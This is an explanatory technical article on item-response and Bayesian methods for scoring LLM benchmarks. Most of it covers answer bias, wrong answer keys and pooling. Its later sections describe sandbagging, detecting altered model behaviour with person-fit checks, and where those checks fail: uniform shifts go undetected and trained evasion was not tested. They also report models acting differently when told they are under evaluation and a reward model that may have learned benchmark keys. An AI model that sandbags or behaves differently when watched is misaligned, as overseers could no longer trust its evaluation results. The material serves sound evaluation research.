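The difference between the full and adjusted rankings depends on the centring rule. Suppose a benchmark has 45 items with the answer "Yes", 45 with "No" and 10 with "7", and a model's effects for these answers are −1, −1 and 2. The effects sum to zero over the three categories but average −0.7 over the 100 items, so leaving them out raises the model's score by 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from θ and adding 0.7 to each effect leaves every predicted success rate unchanged. The effects are then −0.3, −0.3 and 2.7, which average zero over the items, so leaving them out no longer changes the score.

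If the researchers had centred the effects over items instead of categories, every model's average answer effect would have been zero by definition, making its full and adjusted scores identical. The same fit expressed this way would leave Phi at 396 and DeepSeek at 344. Both rules give the same predictions, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

Counting categories equally has a large effect on this benchmark because all 17 numeric categories come from one task, Object Counting, which has 4% of the items but 41% of the categories. DeepSeek's answer effect averages 1.39 on Object Counting and is negative on average in each of the other 23 tasks, so leaving the answer effect out raises DeepSeek's score. In the version with 123 effects, Object Counting has only 14% of the categories, and DeepSeek's adjustment shrinks from 1.30 logits to 0.71.

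The average answer effect is also a poor measure of a preference between two answers. A preference for "Yes" raises success on "Yes" items and lowers it on "No" items. Suppose a model solves 90% of "Yes" items (log-odds of 2.2) and 60% of "No" items (log-odds of 0.4). Half the difference in log-odds, 0.9, measures its preference for "Yes". The average, 1.3, measures how well it tells the two kinds of item apart, and without the preference it would solve 79% of each. If the two answers are equally common, the preference cancels out of the average log-odds, so a score based on that average needs no correction.

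DeepSeek's average effect on "Yes" and "No" items together is −2.24, which reflects its low accuracy (42% to 55%) on those four tasks. The average does not show which of the two words DeepSeek prefers, if either.

### Scoring the label or the text

The researchers also tested whether the clustering depends on how an evaluator scores the answers. They gave 18 open models 2,399 items from BIG-Bench Hard and three other benchmarks, under three protocols. For example, a question might ask which animal is a mammal, with "bottlenose dolphin" as the second of four options. In the first protocol, the prompt lists the options without labels, and the evaluator selects the option whose full text the model assigns the highest probability. The second adds the labels A to D to the prompt but still compares the probabilities of the full texts. The third uses the same prompt as the second but compares the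 probabilities of the labels, so the correct answer is "(B)".

On items with at least three options, scoring the labels instead of the text, with the same prompt, raised the clustering by 0.063 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095) for 17 of the models. The increase was 0.091 when the eighteenth was included, a very small model that scored near chance. Printing the labels while still scoring the text changed the clustering by −0.019 for the 17 models (interval −0.042 to 0.001), so there was no sign that printing the labels was enough to increase it.

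Differences in option length may explain part of the increase. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so longer options tend to get lower values, and the researchers did not correct for this. If length influenced many choices under text scoring, it could have hidden a pattern based on position.

Adding answer effects made the label-based ranking less like the text-based one, with the rank correlation across the 17 models falling from 0.98 to 0.88. One model moved closer to its text-based rank and nine moved further away. The adjusted scores also depend on the centring rule, this time applied over ten labels that were not equally common, so the rule may explain some of the disagreement.

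### When an answer effect is a bias

An answer effect shows that a model's success depends on which answer is correct. This may be because the model favours one answer, but items with different answers can also differ in content. In Navigation, the answer is "Yes" only if all the movements cancel out, so a single mistake usually leads to "No", whichever answer is correct. A model that makes such mistakes would therefore do worse on "Yes" items even if it had no preference for either word.

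This explanation works less well for Web of Lies, which *LiveBench* (2024) describes as finding the truth value of a random Boolean function written as a word problem. Misreading one link in the chain reverses the answer, whether the correct one is "Yes" or "No", so careless reading can't explain why BgGPT solved every "Yes" item and none of the "No" items.

The worked examples in the prompt are another possible cause. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) gave models questions made of random words, with one option marked as correct at random. When they put the correct option in the same position in the five worked examples and the test question, some models scored above 95%. Hugging Face's three examples could have influenced answers to BIG-Bench Hard in a similar way. An evaluator could check this by changing the answers in the examples and seeing whether the answer effects change to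 match.

If the options are lettered, the evaluator can reassign the letters. The leaderboard researchers did this under label scoring, keeping the wording and order of the options fixed. In 43,182 comparisons, the models kept the same option 57% of the time, the same letter 19% of the time and neither 24% of the time. Most choices therefore did not follow the letter. But because the order was fixed, models that kept the same option may have preferred its content or had a habit of choosing, say, the second option.

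Moving the correct option through every position separates a model's position habit from its use of the content. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), three models answered 400 multiple-choice questions on law while seeing only the options. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy when the correct option is in a given position equals the rate at which it picks that position, so its accuracies over the four positions sum to 1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the correct option first and 65% with it last, which shows a strong position habit. But its four accuracies summed to 1.43, so it was also using the content. Amazon's Nova Pro had a sum of 1.09, too close to 1 to distinguish from habit alone.

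Models seem to differ in which habit matters most. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues attributed most of the bias to the labels in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). Removing the labels made GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU much more even across the four answers, while shuffling them barely helped. But replacing the letters with digits or Cyrillic letters hardly changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option.

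An evaluator can test for a preference for "Yes" or "No" by reversing the question. If Navigation asked whether the movements end somewhere other than the starting point, each path would stay the same but its correct answer would switch. A model that favours "No" would then make errors on different paths, while a model that struggles with certain paths would still get those wrong. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on questions about whether a tool would help in a situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Most models said "Yes" too rarely. Of the 16 that also answered reversed questions, four mainly preferred the word "No", while the other 12 were still biased against endorsing the tool after that preference was removed.

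Even reversing a question can fail to reveal a bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models, varying the wording, option order and labels independently. On a scale from −1 to 1, reversing the question shifted GPT-5.6-Luna's answers by only −0.08. But when the model answered with neutral letters, it favoured, by 0.42, whichever letter meant approval of the proposition. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of a −0.91 shift came from the word "no" and its position.

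A preference may also vary with the difficulty of the question. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked the same questions in two formats, one with "Yes" and "No" as the options and one with two written statements. The models leaned towards "No" more in the yes-or-no format, especially when they lacked the relevant knowledge. A single λ for all "No" items would then be too large on items a model knows well and too small on items where it is guessing.

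Whether to correct a score for a confirmed preference depends on what the score is for. A preference can hide real skill, as it did on a set of reading questions where Bhatt and Ivanova's correction raised a Llama model's accuracy from 59% to 88%. But a preference also affects how a model behaves in use. Dong and colleagues compared two models that were about equally accurate at deciding when to call a tool, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. A company choosing between them needs to see that difference. If the model will answer in its own words, the company should test it that way, because a correction estimated from one format often fails in another.

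## Finding wrong answer keys and altered model behaviour

A wrong answer key distorts every model's score, whereas a preference for "Yes" or "No" distorts only the score of the model that has it. If the key to a geometry problem gives 40 and the correct answer is 42, models that solve the problem correctly are marked wrong, while a model that makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key is marked right. Stronger models may then fail the item more often than weaker ones, a pattern the two-parameter formula can fit only if the discrimination a is negative.

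Psychometricians call this kind of mismatch between the answers and the formula "misfit". When it appears in a column of the response matrix, as in the geometry example, it casts doubt on the item. It can also appear in a row, when one model fails items that should be easy for it and solves items that should be hard, which casts doubt on the model or the test conditions.

### Items that stronger models fail more often

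The simplest check for a bad item is how well its results correlate with those of other items. Under the Rasch formula, a model's chance of success rises with θ on every item, so models that solve one item should also tend to solve the others. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) ranked the items of nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items and gave the 50 most suspicious in each to human reviewers. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of the 50. Some flaws were in the scoring, which for one GSM8K item accepted "$7" as the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars but rejected "$7.00".

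Sound items can also correlate negatively with each other if a benchmark measures two abilities and models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other. Items that measure different abilities will then look suspicious. Some flawed items also pass the check. *BenchMarker (2026)* found that multiple-choice questions with writing errors had higher discrimination than others, meaning they separated strong models from weak ones better.

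### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

Land and Bikel audited 20,986 items with the four-parameter formula, where the ceiling d is the success rate that the most able models approach. Three of their seven benchmarks contain factual multiple-choice questions. The other four are preference benchmarks, where each item has a request, two or four responses, and a key marking the best response.

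Fitting everything at once would involve about 80,000 parameters, and the search could easily stop at a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore worked in two stages. They first estimated the abilities from 16,300 items on which success correlated above 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same subset. This left out most of the items with suspicious patterns, which could have distorted the scale. After dropping items with tied or invalid majority answers and items on which all the generative models agreed, they held every θ fixed and fitted a, b, c and d separately for each of the remaining 19,164 items.

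A low d suggests a wrong key, but the raw estimate is a poor way to rank items. It was above 0.999 for 12,357 items and below 0.001 for 151, so items within each group are hard to tell apart. The estimate can also depend on where the search starts. For one mislabelled item, the search stopped at d = 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but starting from another point led to a curve that falls as ability rises.

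Land and Bikel avoided this problem by fitting each item twice more, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. With d = 1, the chance of matching the key rises from c towards 1 as ability increases. With d = 0, the formula becomes

P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b)))

and the chance falls from c towards 0. In the invented example below, both curves have c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0, and only the weakest of four models matches the key.

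| | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chance of a match if d = 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Chance of a match if d = 0 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The four answers together have a probability of 0.31 under the falling curve and less than 0.0001 under the rising one. The average log-likelihoods per model are −0.29 and −2.37, a difference of 2.08 in favour of the falling curve. Land and Bikel rank items by this difference.

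Their differences are much smaller than 2.08 because each curve gets its own best values of a, b and c. But they are averages over models, so a difference of 0.1 across 114 models means the falling curve makes the whole column of answers about 90,000 times as probable, if the models answer independently.

### What the audit found

The table shows what share of the highest-ranked items were mislabelled, leaving out items with no clear best answer.

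| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling comparison | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement of the ten strongest models with the key | 89% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on labelled examples of a, b, c and d | 93% | 90% |
| Low ceiling d | 95% | 87% |
| Disagreement of all models with the key | 80% | 73.5% |
| Low discrimination in a two-parameter fit | 95% | 72.5% |

The forced-ceiling comparison did best, but it beat a simple count of the ten strongest models' failures by only seven items in 200. This suggests that most of the evidence comes from strong models' answers differing from the key. The falling curve fitted better on 874 items, and 81% of these were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 874 items ranked highest by the simple count, the figure was 78.6%.

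Many errors came from the rules that benchmark builders used to create labels. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a concise good response with a long, heavily formatted response that contains a planted flaw, to test whether a judge prefers style to substance. Sometimes the concise version is too short to be useful. For an escargot recipe request, the key ranked a one-sentence summary above a full recipe with measurements and an oven temperature.

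Other errors passed from one benchmark to the next. One textbook problem is to calculate how far a hawk's dropped prey travels. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the key changed to 198.7 when the problem became a ten-option question in MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench inherited that key and used it to decide which of two responses was better, although both gave wrong distances. A third group of items has no single best answer. In one mathematics item, two options differed only by a space in the code that displays the formula.

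The forced-ceiling comparison can't detect a wrong key that every model disagrees with, because success on that item doesn't vary with ability. Land and Bikel inspected 27 such items by hand and judged 22 mislabelled and five a matter of taste. The 22 include four versions of one problem whose reference response miscopies the question but still reaches the right answer, so their standard was strict.

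### Mistakes that strong models share

The percentages in the table depend on reference labels that language models helped to supply. For each item, GPT-5.4 read the arguments of up to three strong models on each side and judged whether the answer key was correct. This makes the test partly circular, because strong models may share a misconception. If they do, they will get an item with a correct key wrong, the falling curve will fit that item better, and GPT-5.4 may judge the key to be wrong because it has the same misconception.

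Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random, and more accurate models agreed more often. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine opinions provided about as much information as two independent ones.

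*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* found even closer agreement. Models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which the study attributes to shared misconceptions. Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, though, and we can't tell from the answers alone how much of the agreement wrong keys caused. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that little can be proved without labels. Two models must share an error if both mark "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, but if both mark only the false statement as true, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth.

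Land and Bikel refitted everything without GPT-5.4's own answers, and the ranking barely changed. This rules out the possibility that those answers directly influenced the ranking, but not that many models share a misconception. Their human review is better evidence. They read every item with a difference above 0.05, except those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many of the errors they describe are easy to confirm without trusting any model. For example, anyone who knows some calculus can check the hawk's 209.1 metres. Truong and colleagues' reviewers, who included two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, also found flaws in many of the items that their statistics had flagged.

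The objection matters most for questions that few people can check. Experts had validated GPQA Diamond's keys, so Land and Bikel treated all 165 as correct. The falling curve still fitted better on six items, or 3.6%, not far below the 4.6% for the whole audit. On these six, weak models seem to have guessed while stronger ones chose a plausible wrong option. Only one of the six was in the top 200, so a very high rank is still some evidence of a wrong key, but a difference in fit just above zero is weak evidence against an expert's key.

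### A reward model that agreed with the wrong keys

An auditor can also use a list of probably wrong keys to examine the models. A model that judges responses on their merits should usually disagree with a wrong key, so one that agrees unusually often may have learned the key itself.

Land and Bikel's panel included six reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them. Developers use these models to train other language models. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys flagged as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. On the factual benchmarks, it agreed with flagged keys no more often than its peers did. Reward models generally did somewhat better on preference items than their overall ability predicted, but the other five did not tend to agree with wrong keys.

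One possible cause is contamination, meaning that benchmark items or their labels were in the training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report collecting 40 million pairs of responses from more than 40 public sources and training on a curated 26 million. With so many public pairs, some could easily overlap with the benchmarks. Another possible cause is over-optimisation, in which developers adjust data and choose among model versions until benchmark scores rise, without the items entering the training set. Liu and colleagues report choosing versions by accuracy on their own human-verified data, which is some evidence against direct tuning to public benchmarks. But benchmarks can still influence training indirectly, through synthetic data that other developers publish and Skywork collects.

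Both causes put a 1 in the response matrix wherever the model matches a wrong key, so the answers can't distinguish between them. Some matches may also have a more innocent cause. Of the 874 flagged items, 262 come from RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the keyed answer is concise and the alternative is long and formatted. Liu and colleagues present resistance to stylistic bias as one of their model's strengths, so it may agree with many of those keys because it learned to discount length and formatting.

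Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about training. Skywork has not released the V2 training data, and searching it might not settle the question. According to *Excess Separability (2026)*, paraphrased items can raise scores without being found by searches for matching strings of words, and a model can memorise an item without this changing its answer. An evaluator could also write new pairs with the same kinds of labelling fault. If the reward model stopped agreeing with the new faulty keys, that would suggest contamination. If it kept agreeing, a learned habit would be more likely, though the test wouldn't show whether over-optimisation caused it.

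### Three dimensions in eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026, used misfit in the rows to detect changes in a model's behaviour. The researchers collected one answer per item from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks totalling 5,255 items. They fitted the two-parameter version to each benchmark separately, using priors to stabilise the discrimination estimates. A four-parameter fit was never better on these benchmarks once they penalised its extra parameters. This doesn't conflict with the audit, which used the ceiling to compare two curve shapes rather than to find the best general description of the data.

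Each model now had one ability estimate per benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, the researchers used factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could account for the correlations among the eight estimates.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
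| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Three may not be the right number, because some statistical criteria favoured two. The factor names are also interpretations. Do-Not-Answer, for instance, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it belongs to the factor called truthfulness.

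OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on it had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so a model can raise its scores on those two and lower its OR-Bench-Hard score by refusing more. Averaging the three scores partly hides this change. Fitting a single ability to all three benchmarks could also make many valid OR-Bench-Hard items look as if they had wrong answer keys, because the models that refuse most would fail them most often.

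### Measuring how surprising a row is

A person-fit statistic measures how well one test-taker's answers match what the fit predicts at that test-taker's ability. The safety study used a common one called l_z. It starts from the log-likelihood of the row,

l = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It then subtracts the value expected at that ability and divides by the standard deviation:

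l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

*Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) gives the numerator as Σ(x − P) logit(P), which makes the statistic easy to compute by hand. On a Rasch test with four items of difficulty −2, −1, 1 and 2, a model that solves any two items gets θ = 0, and its chances of success on the four items are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12.

| Items solved | Probability of the row | l_z |
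|---|---|---|
| The two easiest | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| The two in the middle | 0.021 | −1.79 |
| The two hardest | 0.001 | −4.49 |

All three rows have the same accuracy and ability estimate, but the first is about 400 times as probable as the last. Failing the easiest item contributes −0.88 × 2 = −1.76 to the numerator, while solving it contributes 0.12 × 2 = 0.24.

If the true ability were known, l_z would roughly follow a standard normal distribution on a long test. In practice, θ is estimated to fit the same answers, so l_z varies less than this. Sinharay explains that standard cut-offs therefore flag too few test-takers. The safety study instead took its cut-off from the data, flagging any run with l_z at or below −0.87, the value that 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below. The normal distribution would have given a cut-off of −1.28.

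A low l_z can have causes other than a change in a model's behaviour. BgGPT answered "Yes" to every item in Web of Lies, so it would fail easy "No" items and solve hard "Yes" ones. A second ability or a group of wrong answer keys could also lower l_z.

### Selective and uniform changes in behaviour

The study's main concern was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. To create known cases, the researchers gave models an opening instruction saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They used three versions of the instruction and 196 HarmBench items. Because HarmBench rewards refusal, the extra caution raised the models' measured ability. The experiment therefore tested whether an auditor can detect altered behaviour, but it did not test the detection of deliberately low scores.

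Some instructions applied only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest, and others only when a particular phrase appeared. At a false-positive rate of 10%, person-fit detected 90% of the first kind and 97% of the second. It detected at least 80% with every version of the instruction, but each combination had only 10 or 11 runs. The lowest rate, 8 out of 10, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

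When the instruction applied to every item, person-fit flagged only 35% of runs. A uniform change is like adding a constant to θ. The model still does best on the easiest items and worst on the hardest, so its answers look like those of an ordinary model with a different ability. A statistic that compares a model's answers only with the θ estimated from them cannot detect such a shift.

An auditor who has an earlier estimate of the model's ability can see the change. The uniform instruction moved θ by a median of 1.69 logits, while the selective ones moved it by 0.24 to 0.35. Comparing a new 40-item test with the earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of cases of every kind. But using both gives an unaltered model two chances to fail, so the combined false-positive rate must be at least 10%. The comparison also depends on the earlier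 estimate reflecting the model's normal behaviour, because a model that was already holding back may show no shift.

A third check compares individual answers, for cases where a company may have replaced the model behind a service with another of similar ability. A 40-item ability test could not separate 41 of the 8,911 pairs of models on any benchmark, but these pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. When the researchers collected answers again from 16 services, the check correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. Such comparisons have to allow for ordinary variation, because services typically disagreed with their own earlier results on 25% of TruthfulQA items under a scoring method sensitive to small changes in wording.

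False alarms limit what an auditor can conclude from a single flag. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve altered behaviour, and a person-fit check detects 90% of them but also flags 10% of ordinary runs. It will flag 9 altered runs and 99 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct. The measured detection rates come from models following a blunt instruction, and the researchers warn that these models may be easier to detect than models trained to vary their answers. They did not test whether their checks would detect a model trained to evade them.

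## Bayesian hierarchical models for a few repeated trials

Repeated trials can show whether a surprising answer was luck, but evaluators often can't afford many of them. According to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page, solving a single task on an agentic benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars. A language model may therefore get only two to ten attempts at each item, too few to estimate a success rate from that item alone. A Bayesian hierarchical model estimates all the items together, so each item's estimate also draws on results from the others.

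### Two successes in two trials

Suppose a model solves an item in both of its trials. The raw success rate is 1, but two successes are weak evidence that the model never fails. Suppose also that its success rates on the benchmark's other items follow a Beta(6,4) distribution. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1, and this one has a mean of 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Using it as the prior, we add the two successes to the first parameter and the zero failures to the second. The posterior is Beta(8,4), with a mean of 8/12, or 0.67.

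The prior counts for as much as ten earlier trials, six of them successes, so it affects the estimate more than the two observed trials do. This method is called partial pooling. With no pooling, the estimate would stay at 1, and with complete pooling, every item would have the same estimated rate.

| Result on the item | Raw rate | Estimate with Beta(6,4) | Estimate with Beta(0.6,0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
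| 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Beta(6,4) and Beta(0.6,0.4) both have a mean of 0.6, but Beta(0.6,0.4) has the weight of only one trial and puts most items' solve probabilities close to 0 or 1. The right amount of pooling depends on how much the items really differ. Two trials per item provide some evidence about that, because the model should solve 38% of the items both times under Beta(6,4) and 48% under Beta(0.6,0.4). A hierarchical fit estimates the prior's two parameters from all the items at once.

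Pooling assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes one item from the others. If the model memorised the answer to this item during training, its true success rate on the item may be 1, in which case an estimate of 0.67 would be too low.

### Which data inform each spread

The same idea extends to several language models. Each trial succeeds with probability p, where

logit(p) = θ − b + δ

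θ ~ Normal(0, s_θ)

b ~ Normal(μ, s_b)

δ ~ Normal(0, s_δ)

The sign ~ means "follows the distribution". The average difficulty μ and the three spreads have their own priors. The table shows where the information about each spread comes from when five models attempt each of 100 items three times.

| Spread | Informative data | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, s_θ | Differences between the models' overall results | 5 |
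| Difficulty, s_b | Differences between items that the models share | 100 |
| Model-by-item effects, s_δ | Repeated trials of the same model on the same item | 500 |

The 1,500 answers come from only five models, so s_θ, the standard deviation of ability, has to be estimated from five values. Even if we knew those values exactly, the estimate would have a standard error of about 35% of its value, compared with 7% for the standard deviation of the 100 difficulties. Only more models, not more items or trials, would reduce that 35%. There are 500 model-by-item effects, but three trials give little information about each one, and with a single trial the estimate of their standard deviation, s_δ, would depend almost entirely on its prior.

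A poor estimate of the spread of a set of effects changes the estimate of every effect in the set. Suppose five trials of one model on one item give an estimate of δ = 1, with a standard error of 0.9. In a normal approximation, partial pooling multiplies the estimate by s_δ²/(s_δ² + 0.9²). For the same five answers, the pooled estimate is 0.55 if s_δ is 1, but only 0.10 if s_δ is 0.3.

### HiBayES on coding and reasoning questions

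Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have built a framework for fits of this kind. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, first apply it to one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two domains. For a domain with n questions, the formulas are

correct answers ~ Binomial(n, p)

logit(p) ~ Normal(μ, s)

s ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

The binomial distribution gives the number of successes in n independent trials with the same success rate. A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve, and the one used here puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 logits. The overall mean μ has a much wider prior, centred on a success rate of 50%.

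The software draws samples from the posterior in four separate chains, discards the first 2,000 from each as a warm-up and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. The analyst then checks that the chains agree, that they contain enough effectively independent samples, and that the sampler reported few or no numerical failures (divergences). If sampling goes badly, writing each effect as a mean plus a spread times a standard normal variable often helps. These checks assess the sampling, but they can't show whether the chosen formula or the priors suit the data.

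The estimated success rate was 0.47 on 1,257 coding questions (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 on 6,768 reasoning questions (0.83 to 0.85). With this much data, the Bayesian and conventional methods agree. The raw coding average has a standard error of 0.014, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a conventional 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.50. Luettgau and colleagues note that the standard errors of the raw averages are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals, and warn that conventional statistics may produce overconfidence. But they are comparing 95% intervals with a range of one standard error either side of the average, which covers only about 68%.

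They also prefer their overall estimate, which lies midway between the domains, to the raw average of about 0.78, which mostly reflects the larger reasoning set. This weights the domains equally, which an evaluator can also do by averaging the two domain scores.

These formulas have no term for the item, so they assign every question in a domain the same success rate p. This does not harm the standard error of a single score when each item has one trial, and Luettgau and colleagues kept only the first attempt at each question. The omission matters more when they compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, because an item term would remove shared difficulty from the comparison and make the estimated gap more precise. The gaps were still large enough to detect. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the intervals were 0.47 to 0.53 for GPT-4o and 0.34 to 0.40 for Claude, and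 a conventional t-test also favoured GPT-4o. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software accepts custom formulas, so an analyst can add the item term.

### A spread estimated from two domains

Luettgau and colleagues argue that pooled estimates let us generalise to new contexts with more confidence. For a new domain, that confidence depends on s, the spread between domains, and the example has only two domains, coding and reasoning, from which to estimate s.

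On the logit scale, the two success rates are −0.12 and 1.66, a gap of 1.78. Both domains have so many questions that we can treat these values as known. If we also ignore the loose prior on μ, the posterior for s is proportional to

prior(s) × (1/s) × e^(−1.78²/(4s²))

The most probable value of s then depends heavily on the prior. The last column gives the range that would contain 95% of new domains if s had exactly that value and μ were midway between the two.

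| Prior on s | Most probable s | Range for a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1), as in HiBayES | 0.35 | 52% to 81% |
| HalfNormal(1) | 0.92 | 26% to 93% |
| Flat | 1.26 | 15% to 96% |

Under the HiBayES prior, the range excludes both of the domains it was estimated from, at 47% and 84%. A full analysis would also allow for uncertainty in s and μ, which widens every range. But the prior would still matter, because two domains provide only one difference. The estimates for coding and reasoning hardly change, since thousands of questions outweigh the pooling. The fit is therefore reliable for the two domains it covers but provides little information about a third. An analyst can check for this problem by refitting with a wider prior and seeing which conclusions change.

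### Ten attempts at each agentic task

The third example in HiBayES comes closer to a full item-response model. Luettgau and colleagues tested four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, and ran two of them, o1 and o3-mini, at several levels of reasoning effort. They planned ten attempts at each task, but GPT-4.5-preview has only 789 results, or about five per task.

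Models tended to pass all their attempts at a task or fail them all. To represent this, the fit first computes an expected success rate r from the model, the official difficulty level, the reasoning effort and a task effect that all models share. The actual rate then varies around r:

p ~ Beta(rφ, (1 − r)φ)

Here φ has the same role as the total of ten in Beta(6,4), and a small φ pushes rates towards 0 and 1. Every combination of model, task and effort level gets its own p, so the formula has no δ term, but the Beta draw serves a similar purpose. However, a model's draws at low and high effort on the same task are independent, whereas a real strength on a task would probably persist across effort levels.

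This version predicted the data better than a binomial version with the same shared task effects, on a criterion that penalises extra flexibility. The result suggests that success rates vary in ways that ability and shared difficulty don't explain.

Luettgau and colleagues also compared their model with a version that left out reasoning effort. That version lacked the Beta draws too, so its worse fit does not show that effort matters. The estimated effort effects are better evidence. They were clearly positive for o3-mini at every difficulty level, and for o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview were close to zero, but neither model's effort varied, so those values reflect the prior.

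### Why overlapping intervals do not show equivalence

According to Luettgau and colleagues, one advantage of Bayesian intervals is that they can show that two models perform equally well. Their rule treats two models as different if the models' 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. If the intervals overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive.

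The last part of the rule is wrong because uncertainty about whether two models differ is not evidence that they are equal. In the invented examples below, each model's success rate has a uniform prior, and the last column comes from the posterior of the difference between the two rates.

| Model A | Model B | Verdict by overlap | Chance that the true rates are within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
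| 700 of 1,000 | 7 of 10 | Equivalent | 29% |
| 7,000 of 10,000 | 7,010 of 10,000 | Inconclusive | Over 99% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 740 of 1,000 | Inconclusive | 69% |

In the first row, the interval for A runs from 67% to 73% and the interval for B from 39% to 89%. B could be far better or far worse than A, and the rule reports equivalence only because B has so little data. In the second row, the evidence is excellent that the models are close, but the rule requires one interval to lie inside the other, which rarely happens when their widths are almost the same. In the third row, the verdict is "inconclusive" because the intervals partly overlap, even though there is a 98% chance that B is better.

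An analyst can instead choose a margin before seeing the results and examine the difference between the two models' success rates directly. The analyst subtracts one rate from the other in every posterior sample and counts how often the result falls within the margin. If both models took the same items, the fit should include item effects so that shared difficulty cancels.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), also from the AI Security Institute, used a margin in this way to test whether ending an evaluation early changes the score. Across nine evaluations, the estimated average change was 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 97% interval, −0.002 to 0.003, lay well inside the chosen margin of ±0.02, which is direct evidence that the average effect of stopping early was negligible.

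### A pilot with twenty items

A small safety study shows how much an interval can depend on the way a fit handles items. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests whether models behave differently when a prompt describes a request as part of an internal safety evaluation. The study used 20 requests, each in two wordings, and presented them as an evaluation, as a live user's message or as a standalone request. Each model answered every combination seven times, giving 840 answers per model.

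The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-3, an open model, refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation label and 47.5% under the neutral one. Its base model refused 25.7% of the time under both labels. The quantity of interest is how much more the evaluation label changed the log-odds of refusal in the tuned model than in the base model.

Burnat and Davidson estimated the same quantity in two ways. A logistic regression with clustered standard errors treats the 20 items as independent units and allows any pattern of correlation within an item. A Bayesian fit gives each item a random intercept, an item effect drawn from a shared normal distribution.

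| Method | Effect on refusal | Effect on harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered regression | 0.48 (0.00 to 0.96) | −0.99 (−1.85 to −0.13) |
| Random intercepts | 0.67 (0.39 to 0.94) | −1.15 (−1.80 to −0.51) |

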